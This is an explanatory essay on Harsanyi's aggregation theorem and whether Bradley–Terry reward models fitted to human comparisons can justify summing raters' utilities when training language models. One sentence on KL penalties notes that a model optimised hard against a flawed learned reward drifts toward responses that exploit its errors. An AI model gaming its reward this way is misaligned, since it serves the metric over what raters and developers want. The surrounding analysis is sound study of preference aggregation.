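# Harsanyi's aggregation theorem and reward models learned from comparisons

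## Utilities, lotteries and reward models

John Harsanyi published his aggregation theorem, a result in welfare economics, in 1955. It gives conditions under which, if each member of a group ranks gambles by expected utility, a ranking on behalf of the whole group must follow a weighted sum of the members' utilities. For decades its readers were mostly economists and moral philosophers, who argued over whether it supports utilitarianism. Some people who train language models now read it too. They collect judgments from many people who disagree, reduce those judgments to one number for each response, and would like a reason to think that addition is the right way to combine them.

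The theorem can provide that reason only if the numbers are the right kind. Economists and machine-learning engineers both assign numbers to outcomes and average them, but they get the numbers from different evidence.

### How a reward model learns from choices

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing, then fine-tune it on example answers written by people. Good examples are slow and expensive to write, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is often no single right answer to imitate. So in a further stage people compare responses, which most people find easier than writing them. A rater, a person whose judgments serve as training data, reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset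 of such judgments. When asked who is president of South Africa, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater chose the second response.

Some developers ask people how much better one response is, as well as which one they prefer. Early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". But according to Lambert in *Lecture 8* of a course on these methods, almost everyone reduces such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training on them.

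To turn choices into scores, developers fit a Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It gives every response a reward r, and it makes the chance of a choice depend on the difference between two rewards:

P(rater picks a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 5 gives it more than 99%. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to derive this curve, in which a rater perceives each reward with some random error and picks the response whose perceived reward is higher. If the errors follow the bell-like Gumbel distribution, the result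 is exactly the logistic formula.

Nobody observes r directly. A neural network supplies it, usually a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means maximizing the average log-likelihood over n comparisons:

(1/n) × Σ log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The result is a learned reward, which scores any response to any prompt, including responses no rater has seen. The fit pushes the rewards of two responses far apart when raters nearly always prefer the same one, and keeps them close when raters split. If 73 of 100 choices on some pair go to response a, the best-fitting gap for that pair taken alone is log(73/27), or about 1.

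The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the data cannot determine where zero lies. The data do constrain the unit, because doubling every reward changes the predictions. The size of the fitted rewards therefore depends on how consistently raters choose.

The rater does not appear in the formula either. Developers usually combine everyone's comparisons into one dataset and fit one function to it without distinguishing between raters, which gives a pooled reward. As Halpern and colleagues observe, this procedure treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. If the conflicts are real differences in what people want, the pooled reward is already a compromise between them whose terms nobody chose.

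### From rewards to lotteries

In the last stage the developers train the language model itself to earn a high reward. For each prompt they maximize

(average reward of the model's responses) − τ × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another and is zero when the two match. τ is the weight of the penalty. Developers include the penalty because the learned reward has errors, and a model trained to maximise it without restraint will drift towards responses that score highly because of those errors.

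If nothing else limits what the model can do, the exact solution makes the new probability of each response proportional to its old probability times e^(r/τ). If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, training moves the odds in favor of the higher-reward response to about 2.7 to 1 when τ is 1, and to about 55 to 1 when τ is 0.25. So the size of a reward gap matters at this stage, as well as which response has the higher reward.

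A language model gives a probability to every possible response to a prompt and draws one. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) therefore defines a language model as a map from prompts to probability distributions over responses. Decision theorists would call each such distribution a lottery, meaning a set of outcomes with a stated probability for each. A single certain response is the special case in which one outcome has probability 1. Apart from the penalty, then, a developer who prefers the model with the higher average reward is ranking lotteries by the average of a number attached to their outcomes. This assumes that the preferences over lotteries can be represented by such an average, and expected-utility theory gives the conditions under which a person's preferences can be.

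### The expected-utility axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern identified four conditions that a person's preferences among lotteries must meet for such averages to represent them.

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
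- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This excludes outcomes so terrible that the person would accept no chance of them, however tiny, for the sake of an ordinary improvement.
- Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble on A to the same gamble on B, when both gambles have the same chance of winning and the same prize C for losing. The part that the two gambles share makes no difference.

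*Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) gives a compact form of the theorem, in which a person's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if the person acts to maximize expected utility. An expected-utility function assigns a number to each outcome so that the probability-weighted average of these numbers ranks lotteries as the person does.

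The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses an example to show how preferences over lotteries determine utilities. Suppose a person ranks three holidays, with Cardiff first, Bangkok second and Amsterdam last. Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. Bangkok's utility is then the chance of Cardiff that makes a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam exactly as good, to that person, as a sure trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, Bangkok's utility is 3/4.

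The same method works for any number of outcomes. An outcome's score is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. To compare two lotteries, we can use independence to replace each prize with its equivalent gamble. Each lottery then reduces to a single overall chance of the best outcome, which is the probability-weighted average of its prizes' scores. The person prefers the lottery with the higher chance of the best outcome.

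The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok would be at 4, still three quarters of the way up. If every utility u becomes a × u + b, with a greater than zero, then the average over any lottery changes in the same way and all rankings stay the same. Conversely, once the two end points have their numbers, the person's indifferences determine all the others. Preferences therefore fix utilities only up to the choice of zero and unit, so the numbers can't be compared between people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two people can share every preference over these holidays, lotteries included, even though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other would find it merely the least bad option.

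It is doubtful whether real raters satisfy the axioms. Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, writes that the theorem in theory gives designers "license" to build reward functions, but then gives reasons for doubt: preferences drift during labelling, they shift with how the interface presents the options, and one number has to represent many qualities. That seems a fair description of people labelling text for hours. These problems matter more if a developer treats the axioms as a prediction of what raters will click than if the developer uses them as a standard for considered preferences.

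### Three kinds of scale

Numbers on outcomes can record quite different facts about a person, and they look alike on the page.

The least informative scale records only the order of outcomes. Any numbers will do as long as better outcomes get higher ones, so their averages mean nothing. For example, a coin flip between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while a coin flip between outcomes numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, which favours the first flip. But the top outcome could just as well be numbered 10 instead of 5, which would raise the second flip's average to 5 and favour it instead.

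A preference-strength value v also records how the gaps compare in size. The difference v(w) − v(x) exceeds v(y) − v(z) exactly when w is better than x by more than y is better than z. This definition does not involve chance. Both v and an expected-utility function have an arbitrary zero and unit, but the gaps in expected utility are determined by choices among lotteries. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, use an example with oranges to show why the two scales can differ.

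A person is indifferent between three oranges for certain and a coin flip between eight oranges and none. The flip yields four on average, so textbooks would classify this person as disliking risk. But if going from none to three feels like as big a gain as going from three to eight, then three oranges sit halfway up both the preference-strength scale and the expected-utility scale. The person values each further orange less, and that alone explains the choice. A neighbour feels the same about the gains but would accept as few as two sure oranges in place of the coin flip. Two oranges are then halfway up the neighbour's expected-utility scale but less than halfway up in preference strength, because the neighbour also dislikes the gamble itself. Dyer and Sarin call this separate attitude to risk a person's relative risk attitude, which is the shape of their expected-utility function plotted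 against their preference-strength value.

| Scale | A question that elicits it | Changes that lose nothing | Can it rank lotteries by averaging? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order only | Bangkok or Amsterdam? | Any that keep the order | No |
| Preference-strength value | Is Bangkok further above Amsterdam than Cardiff is above Bangkok? | New zero, new unit | Only for someone whose relative risk attitude is neutral |
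| Expected-utility function | What chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, is as good as Bangkok? | New zero, new unit | Yes |

Harsanyi held that a person's choices among lotteries should reflect only strength of preference. Dyer and Sarin record that Daniel Ellsberg and Peter Fishburn, among others, rejected this because the axioms for strength of preference don't mention risk. Field evidence leans against Harsanyi's view, at least as a description of how people choose. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* reports measurements of both in 253 farmers over two consecutive years and finds that they are distinct traits. A Bradley–Terry reward comes from how often people choose one response over another, not from any of the questions in the table, and a developer has to establish whether it matches any of the three scales.

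### Ann, Ben and three responses

A small case makes these distinctions concrete. Someone writes to a chatbot that a prescribed painkiller has worn off two hours early and asks whether it is safe to take another tablet now. The model could give a full answer, with doses and intervals. It could give a hedged answer, which explains the danger in general terms and tells the person to ring a pharmacist first. Or it could refuse. Two raters, Ann and Ben, have the following expected utilities:

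| | Full answer | Hedged answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

Ann thinks people deserve the information, and finds the hedged answer nearly as good as the full one. She would trade the hedged answer only for a lottery with at least a 90% chance of the full answer and a refusal otherwise. Ben worries about overdoses. He would trade the hedged answer only for a lottery with at least a 60% chance of a refusal and the full answer otherwise.

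Ann and Ben rank the three responses in opposite orders, so they disagree about every pair. But both prefer the hedged answer to a coin flip between the full answer and the refusal. The flip is worth 0.5 to each of them, while the hedged answer is worth 0.9 to Ann and 0.6 to Ben. A model that answers this prompt in full half the time and refuses the other half gives them this coin flip in practice. Their rankings alone don't show that they agree, because if the hedged answer were worth 0.3 to Ann, she would rank the responses the same way but prefer the coin flip.

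Adding the two rows gives 1 for the full answer, 1.5 for the hedged answer and 1 for the refusal, so the hedged answer has the highest total. But the numbers 0, 6 and 10 represent Ben's preferences just as well as 0, 0.6 and 1. With the larger numbers, the totals are 1, 6.9 and 10, and the refusal has the highest total.

Researchers working on language models already cite Harsanyi's theorem as a reason to add numbers like these across people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) identifies it as the usual technical argument for aligning AI with people's aggregate preferences, a practice the paper criticizes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, use the theorem to justify learning a reward that adds up users' utilities, but concede in a footnote that their utilities concern sure outcomes, whereas the theorem's concern lotteries. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues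 (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, give each person a separate Bradley–Terry utility and cite the same theorem to justify considering only weighted sums. The theorem is about people who rank lotteries by expected utility. A record of which response each rater clicked does not show that the fitted numbers are utilities of that kind, or how much weight each person's should get.

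## What Harsanyi's theorem says and how it is proved

Suppose someone has to rank lotteries over responses on behalf of Ann and Ben. Economists call this person a social planner or a moral observer. When a company trains a language model, whoever chooses the reward has this role, because a reward ranks lotteries by their average score. Harsanyi's theorem restricts how this person can rank lotteries while still siding with Ann and Ben whenever they agree.

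### The premises and the conclusion

Start with a set of responses and all the lotteries over them. For any two lotteries p and q, this set also contains their mixtures, which run p with some probability λ and q with probability 1 − λ. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, made three assumptions about how people and the collective rank these lotteries:

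- Each person ranks them by expected utility.
- The collective ranks the same lotteries by expected utility.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the collective. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

Let u₁, …, uₙ be the expected-utility functions of the n people, and let W be the collective's. By the theorem, there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

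W(p) = a₁ × u₁(p) + … + aₙ × uₙ(p) + b

Here u₁(p) is the expected utility of p, and a₁, …, aₙ are the weights. The constant b shifts the zero point of the collective's utility scale but doesn't change the collective's ranking. Mathematicians call a weighted sum plus a constant an affine function.

None of the premises involves adding utilities across people, comparing one person's utility with another's, or treating people fairly. The sum comes from applying expected utility to both the individuals and the collective, and linking the two through cases where everyone is indifferent. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) recount in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* that the economist Amartya Sen accepted the mathematics and disputed only whether it supports utilitarianism.

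The phrase "the same lotteries" also implies that everyone uses the same probabilities. *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2016) distinguishes between risk, where the probabilities are given, as in roulette, and uncertainty, where they aren't, as in betting on a horse race. Harsanyi's theorem is about risk. A language model's choice between a full answer and a refusal is also a case of risk, since the developer can compute the chance of each. Whether a second painkiller would harm the person asking is more like the horse race, and Ann and Ben may give different odds. Mongin and Pivato emphasise that the theorem does not extend well to people with different beliefs.

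### Which Pareto condition gives which weights

Pareto indifference allows negative weights. Hänni (2023), in *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem*, points out that a collective whose utility is minus the sum of everyone's utilities satisfies the condition. Such a collective is indifferent whenever all its members are, but it opposes everything they unanimously want. Excluding it takes a stronger condition. De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, worked out which weights each version of the Pareto condition guarantees:

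| Condition | What the collective must do | Weights that then exist |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | Be indifferent whenever everyone is | Any sign |
| Semistrong Pareto | Find p at least as good as q whenever everyone does | None negative |
| Strong Pareto | Satisfy Semistrong Pareto, and strictly prefer p if at least one person also does | All positive |
| Weak Pareto | Strictly prefer p whenever everyone strictly does | None negative and at least one positive, if everyone strictly agrees about some pair |

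The converse also holds for the conditions in the top three rows. For example, a collective utility satisfies Strong Pareto exactly when we can write it as a sum with positive weights.

Weak Pareto needs its proviso because people's interests can be exactly opposed. If Ann valued the hedged answer at 0.4 instead of 0.9, her utility and Ben's would add up to 1 for every response, so any lottery that was better for her would be worse for him. Weak Pareto would then never apply, and the developer could rank the responses in any way without violating it. With Ann's actual utilities the proviso holds, because she and Ben both prefer the hedged answer to a coin flip between the full answer and the refusal.

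According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, 2025), Harsanyi used the indifference condition and suggested in a footnote adding a strong version. For some time it was unclear whether the strong version guarantees positive weights. Coulhon and Mongin (*Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities*, 1989) thought this guarantee could fail when one person's utility is a combination of other people's. De Meyer and Mongin's later proof covers that case too. Many sets of weights may then fit, but at least one set is entirely positive.

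### An argument with fruit

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain where the addition comes from with an example about dividing fruit, told here with Ann and Ben. Each receives one piece of fruit and cares only about their own. Both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has a utility scale with a coconut at 0 and a banana at 1. An apple is worth 0.8 to Ann, and a strawberry is worth 0.6 to Ben. On the collective's scale, a coconut for each of them scores 0 and a banana for each scores 1.

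What should the collective's score be when Ann gets an apple and Ben gets a strawberry? Consider two ways of using a coin:

- Correlated prizes: on heads Ann gets the apple and Ben the strawberry, and on tails both get coconuts.
- Anti-correlated prizes: on heads Ann gets the apple and Ben a coconut, and on tails Ann gets a coconut and Ben the strawberry.

In both cases Ann has an even chance of an apple and Ben has an even chance of a strawberry. Each of them is therefore indifferent between the two arrangements, and by Pareto indifference so is the collective. Since the collective ranks lotteries by expected utility, the averages must match (Ann's fruit comes first in each bracket):

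½ W(apple, strawberry) + ½ W(coconut, coconut) = ½ W(apple, coconut) + ½ W(coconut, strawberry)

Two coconuts score 0, so doubling both sides gives

W(apple, strawberry) = W(apple, coconut) + W(coconut, strawberry)

The collective's score for the pair is now a sum of two parts, one for each person. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a lottery with an 80% chance of a banana and a 20% chance of a coconut. If Ben has a coconut either way, he is indifferent too, so Ann's part, W(apple, coconut), is 0.8 times W(banana, coconut). By the same reasoning, Ben's part, W(coconut, strawberry), is 0.6 times W(coconut, banana). The weights are W(banana, coconut) and W(coconut, banana), the collective's scores for giving one person the best fruit and the other the worst. If both weights are 0.5, an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Ben score 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7.

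Anyone who cares about equality may want to object to the collective treating the two arrangements as equally good. When the prizes are anti-correlated, one person always gets a coconut while the other does better, but when they are correlated, Ann and Ben do well or badly together. Pareto indifference still requires the collective to be indifferent between the two arrangements, because Ann and Ben each are.

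### The proof

The fruit argument requires that we can change one person's prize without changing the other's. We can't do that with responses, because Ann and Ben are judging the same text. Coulhon and Mongin give a short proof without this requirement.

Suppose two lotteries give Ann the same expected utility as each other, and also give Ben the same expected utility as each other. Both people are then indifferent, so the collective is as well, and W has the same value for the two lotteries. If we know the expected utilities that a lottery gives to Ann and Ben, we therefore need no other information about it to find W. In symbols, there is a function F such that

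W(p) = F(u_Ann(p), u_Ben(p))

So far F could be any function, such as a product or a minimum. Mixing lotteries rules these out. Let p give the pair of expected utilities x, and let q give the pair y. A mixture that runs p with probability λ gives Ann and Ben the pair λx + (1 − λ)y, because their expected utilities are averages. The collective's utility for the mixture is λW(p) + (1 − λ)W(q) for the same reason. Therefore

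F(λx + (1 − λ)y) = λF(x) + (1 − λ)F(y)

With the three responses about the painkiller, the pairs that some lottery can achieve fill a triangle with corners at (1, 0), (0.9, 0.6) and (0, 1). If we plot F as a height above this triangle, the equation means that the height changes at a constant rate along every straight line, so the surface is flat, though it may be tilted. The formula for such a surface is a weighted sum of the two coordinates plus a constant, as the theorem claims. For n people, Coulhon and Mongin take a point inside the set of achievable utilities, treat it as the origin, and extend F from there to a linear function on the whole space.

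The stronger Pareto conditions constrain the signs of the weights. We can find the sign of Ann's weight by comparing the hedged answer with a lottery that gives the full answer 40% of the time and a refusal 60% of the time. Ben's expected utility is 0.6 either way, while Ann gets 0.9 from the hedged answer and 0.4 from the lottery. The collective's utility for the hedged answer minus its utility for the lottery is therefore 0.5 times Ann's weight. Semistrong Pareto requires the collective to find the hedged answer at least as good, so Ann's weight can't be negative. Under Strong Pareto it must be positive. The same argument works for Ben's weight with a lottery of 90% full answer and 10% refusal, since Ann is then indifferent, while Ben gets 0.6 from the hedged answer and 0.1 from the lottery.

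In some groups no pair of lotteries isolates one person like this. For those groups, De Meyer and Mongin use a geometric argument. For every pair of lotteries, they record how much the collective and each person gain or lose by switching from one to the other. The Pareto condition forbids switches in which the collective loses but no person does. A plane can separate the possible switches from the forbidden ones, and its slope gives weights with the right signs.

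The theorem holds, but Harsanyi's own proofs of it were less rigorous. Coulhon and Mongin find that his 1955 argument lacks precision and that his 1977 version contains a mistake. *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) notes that he made implicit assumptions that the result doesn't need.

### Three responses, then four

If Ann and Ben each have a weight of 0.5, the collective utilities are half the earlier totals: 0.5 for the full answer, 0.75 for the hedged answer and 0.5 for the refusal.

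With only three responses, Pareto indifference does not restrict the developer's scores. Ann's and Ben's utilities differ enough that Ann and Ben are never both indifferent between two different lotteries over these responses, so the condition never applies. Any three scores a developer chooses are therefore a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities plus a constant. For example, a perverse developer might score the full answer at 1, the hedged answer at 0 and the refusal at 1. These scores equal 3 − 2 × u_Ann − 2 × u_Ben, which has the form the theorem requires, with a weight of −2 on each person.

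Only the signs of the weights rule this developer out. In the comparisons used to find those signs, Semistrong Pareto requires the hedged answer to score at least as high as both the 40/60 lottery and the 90/10 lottery. If the full answer scores 1 and the refusal 0, the hedged answer must score at least 0.9. At exactly 0.9, the collective utility is the same as Ann's, and Ben's weight is zero.

Suppose the model has a fourth possible response, pasting in the manufacturer's leaflet, which is worth 0.5 to both Ann and Ben. Both are then indifferent between the leaflet and a coin flip between the full answer and the refusal. The indifference condition requires the collective to be indifferent too, so the leaflet must score halfway between those two responses. If both score 0.5, the leaflet must also score 0.5. A developer who gives it 0.6, perhaps because it looks professional, has introduced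 a preference that neither rater holds, and no weights can reproduce those scores.

Hänni's proof for a finite number of outcomes turns this into a general test. Each person's utilities form a list of numbers, one per response, and so do the collective's. If the collective's list isn't a weighted sum of the others plus a constant, some shift of probability between responses leaves every person's expected utility unchanged but alters the collective's. In the example, if each response starts with a 25% chance, moving five percentage points from the full answer and five from the refusal to the leaflet leaves Ann's and Ben's expected utilities the same but raises the developer's average score by 0.01.

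For two people with independent utilities, each response beyond the third adds one more constraint of this kind. Many preference datasets contain only two responses per prompt. Pareto indifference then holds automatically if at least one rater prefers one response to the other, because no two distinct lotteries over them leave everyone indifferent. A developer who looks only at such pairs, one prompt at a time, therefore can't tell whether the pooled reward satisfies Pareto indifference in general.

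### When the weights are unique

Once the zero and unit of every person's utility and of the collective's are fixed, the weights are unique if and only if, for each person, there is a pair of lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that person is not. This condition is called Independent Prospects in Pivato's compact version of the theorem, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*. Ann and Ben satisfy it, since the 40/60 lottery isolates Ann and the 90/10 lottery isolates Ben. If the unit of the collective's utility is not fixed, the weights can all be multiplied by a common factor, but their ratios stay the same.

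A third rater, Cara, has utilities of 0.5 for the full answer, 0.75 for the hedged answer and 0.5 for the refusal, which are the averages of Ann's and Ben's. The collective utility is the same whether the weights are 0.5 on Ann and 0.5 on Ben, all the weight is on Cara, or the weights are 0.25 on Ann, 0.25 on Ben and 0.5 on Cara. So we can't tell from the collective ranking how much Cara's opinion counted.

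Coulhon and Mongin prove that the weights fail to be unique exactly when someone's utility is a weighted sum of other people's plus a constant. Over m responses, at most m − 1 people can avoid this, so three responses allow at most two. Many more people can avoid it across all the prompts that a model might receive, but if two raters have identical utilities, the ranking still determines only their combined weight.

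Even when the weights are unique, they depend on the units chosen for each person's utilities. Rescaling Ben's utilities to 0, 6 and 10, which represent the same preferences, cuts his weight from 0.5 to 0.05 without changing the collective ranking. So a developer who reports giving two raters "equal weight" also needs to specify the units for the claim to have a definite meaning.

The theorem also concerns one fixed set of preferences. If Ann changes her mind about hedged answers, the theorem applies to her new utilities, but it doesn't imply that her weight stays the same. d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, count this among the main objections to treating the theorem as a foundation for utilitarianism, which uses the same weights whatever people want. Coulhon and Mongin obtain constant weights by also requiring that the collective's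 utility for a lottery depend only on the utility numbers it gives people, not on the preferences behind those numbers. If the collective must also treat people interchangeably, the weights become equal, though someone still has to decide which of Ann's many equivalent utility functions to use.

### When unanimity holds only approximately

No real reward will satisfy a Pareto condition exactly. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, works out how much of the theorem survives if the collective goes against unanimous preferences by no more than a fixed amount ε. In the relaxed version of Semistrong Pareto, whenever everyone finds p at least as good as q, the collective utility must satisfy

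W(p) ≥ W(q) − ε

The collective may therefore prefer q, but by at most ε. Nascimento proves that this holds if and only if some weighted sum with nonnegative weights, plus a constant, is within ε/2 of W for every lottery. Relaxing Pareto indifference in the same way gives the same bound, but the weights can have any sign. With finitely many responses, the bound for Semistrong Pareto is exact, because the distance from W to the nearest such sum is half the worst violation.

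For example, the developer who overvalued the leaflet scored the full answer 0.5, the hedged answer 0.75, the refusal 0.5 and the leaflet 0.6. The worst violation is 0.1, so there should be a weighted sum within 0.05 of all four scores. One such sum is 0.4 × u_Ann + 0.4 × u_Ben + 0.15, which gives 0.55, 0.75, 0.55 and 0.55. Whenever the developer's scores for two lotteries differ by more than ε = 0.1, this sum ranks them the same way. The developer's scores for the leaflet and the full answer differ by exactly 0.1, and the sum makes them equal.

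An ε of 0.1 has to be judged against the spread of the collective's scores, because doubling W also doubles ε. Rescaling Ann's or Ben's utility doesn't change the bound. If ε is as large as the gap between the collective's best and worst outcomes, every ranking passes. In one of Nascimento's examples, there are three outcomes, and two people with opposite interests are both indifferent between outcomes 2 and 3. The collective scores outcome 1 at 0, outcome 2 at some number α and outcome 3 at 1. If α is 0.8, a weighted sum comes within 0.1 of the collective's scores. If α is 0, the violation is as large as the entire range, and no useful approximation exists.

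Training with a small τ can also magnify a small violation. When τ is 0.02, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a response by about 148. A developer who optimizes strongly therefore needs a much smaller ε than one who changes the model only slightly.

Nascimento relaxes only the Pareto condition. The people and the collective must still satisfy the expected-utility axioms exactly, so the result doesn't apply to raters whose preferences violate them. Positive weights are also harder to guarantee than non-negative ones, since the obvious approximate version of Strong Pareto isn't enough.

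### How the theorem reached AI alignment

By January 2013 the argument had appeared on LessWrong, a forum that hosted many early discussions of AI risk. The post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applied it to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to have a powerful AI act on what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer. Such an AI would need to combine everyone's preferences into one utility function. Many readers disliked adding utilities, often because one person with enormous utilities could dominate the total. According to the post, however, an AI that combines utilities any other way may make a choice that is worse for every person.

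Instead of assuming Pareto indifference, the post derives it from Weak Pareto and the assumption that everyone prefers some option C to some option D. If everyone is indifferent between A and B, then mixing a small chance of C into A and the same chance of D into B makes everyone prefer the mixture containing A. The AI must therefore prefer that mixture too, however small the chance. By continuity, the AI can't strictly prefer B to A. Swapping A and B shows that it can't strictly prefer A to B either.

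The post also uses the theorem to argue against adding a separate term for equality to the AI's utility function, because the AI might then choose something that everybody opposes. This is right if the premises hold, but one commenter answered that when people dislike a theorem's conclusion, it makes sense to ask which premise they reject. Other comments questioned the premises. One pointed out that the post assumed a fixed population with fixed preferences without saying so, and the post's author added the assumption explicitly. Another observed that humans don't satisfy the expected-utility axioms. A longer exchange concerned two agents who might accept a fair lottery over who gets control of the universe but would reject handing it to either of them outright. No expected-utility maximizer can have that preference.

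A decade later, Hänni listed cases where the theorem might apply, including families, the European Union, and an AI agent acting for a collection of humans. Hänni warned that for quite a few of the listed cases, it is far from obvious how the theorem applies or whether it does.

### The premises to check

A developer who wants to justify a summed reward by Harsanyi's theorem needs all of the following to hold, at least approximately:

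- The reward learned from each rater's choices is that rater's expected-utility function, up to its zero and unit.
- The raters and the collective rank the same lotteries over the same outcomes. If the model acts in the world, those outcomes include the results of its actions as well as the text it produces.
- Everyone assigns the same probabilities to those outcomes.
- The collective ranks lotteries by expected utility.
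- The collective is indifferent whenever all the raters are, and it also satisfies one of the stronger Pareto conditions if the weights are not to be negative.
- The developer has fixed the units of the raters' utilities on some stated basis. Without this, the weights have no definite meaning.
- The group of raters and their preferences stay the same for as long as the developer uses the weights, or the developer has a separate reason for keeping the weights when they change.

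## Testing whether a Bradley–Terry reward is an expected-utility function

It is easiest to examine whether a rater's learned reward is their expected-utility function if Ann and Ben have separate reward models instead of a pooled one, and will compare the same responses as many times as the developer asks. Even then, the answer depends on why Ann sometimes picks the response she likes less.

### What comparisons of sure responses can establish

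In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out how much of a reward function a learner could recover from unlimited data of different kinds. They consider agents that move through a series of states and collect a reward at each step. The total reward along a path is its return. A response to a prompt is a path with only one step. For each kind of data, they list the changes to the reward function that would leave the data unchanged, since no amount of that data can rule those changes out.

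If people compare paths without error, their choices determine little more than the order of the returns. In every environment, multiplying all the rewards by a positive number leaves every comparison the same. In some environments, so does any change that keeps the rewards in order and leaves zero fixed. In others, the choices determine slightly more because returns are sums of rewards. For example, if people prefer a path with two small rewards to a path with one large reward, the two small rewards must add up to more than the large one. Single responses involve no such sums, so error-free comparisons between them determine only the order of their rewards.

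If people do make mistakes, and the chance of a mistake follows the logistic curve, their comparisons determine the return of every complete path up to an added constant. These comparisons provide more information than error-free ones because the rate of mistakes depends on the size of the gap between the two returns. A rater who never errs picks the better path every time, whether the gap is 1 or 2.

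Error-free choices between lotteries fix returns up to the choice of zero and unit, as von Neumann and Morgenstern showed. For single responses, the results are:

| Data, in unlimited supply | What they fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free comparisons of sure responses | The order | Any change that keeps the order |
| Comparisons of sure responses with logistic errors | The size of every reward gap | The zero |
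| Error-free comparisons of lotteries | The size of every gap relative to the others | The zero and the unit |

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of what can go wrong when a learner has only the order of the outcomes. An agent can take a safe action worth 0, or gamble on an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. The gamble is better than the safe action if the win is worth 11, but worse if it is worth 9. In both cases, an error-free rater who compares the three outcomes ranks the win first, the safe outcome second and the loss last, so the learner receives the same data and can't tell which action is better.

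In principle, logistic errors would solve this problem. A rater whose mistakes follow the logistic curve would choose the safe outcome over a win of 9 about once in 8,100 comparisons, and over a win of 11 about once in 60,000. But a developer would have to ask about the same pair tens of thousands of times to tell the two cases apart.

### What the size of a gap depends on

The result in the second row of the table would justify treating a Bradley–Terry reward as more than an ordering. Skalse and colleagues warn that it depends "very heavily" on the precise form of the errors and on unlimited data, in which every pair comes up many times. Many other kinds of error would not reveal the size of the gaps. They also think real human judgments are unlikely to fit the assumed model perfectly.

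Economists have the same difficulty with choices in general. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) explains that without some assumption about errors, choice frequencies give no information about preferences, not even their order. Suppose a person picks x over y 60% of the time. On those occasions x might seem better by 1, and on the others y might seem better by 3. Then y seems better by 0.6 on average, although the person usually picks x.

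If errors are symmetric, the response that the person picks more often is the one they prefer. To compare the sizes of gaps, economists usually make the stronger assumption that errors have the same distribution for every pair. They call this assumption Fechnerian, after the nineteenth-century psychologist Gustav Fechner. The Bradley–Terry model makes it too, and also specifies the shape of the distribution.

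Whether people appear to maximize expected utility can depend on what researchers assume about the size of people's errors. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 2000 study by Buschena and Zilberman that analysed the same dataset under two assumptions. When the study assumed errors of the same size throughout, rival theories did better than expected-utility theory, but when it let the size vary, none did.

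Response times can replace some of these assumptions, because people usually decide faster when one option is much better. If a person picks x most of the time, and their occasional choices of y are not much faster than their choices of x, then they prefer x, whatever the distribution of the errors. A labelling tool could easily record these times. They would make the developer more confident about how the rater ranks the options, but they wouldn't reveal the rater's preferences over lotteries.

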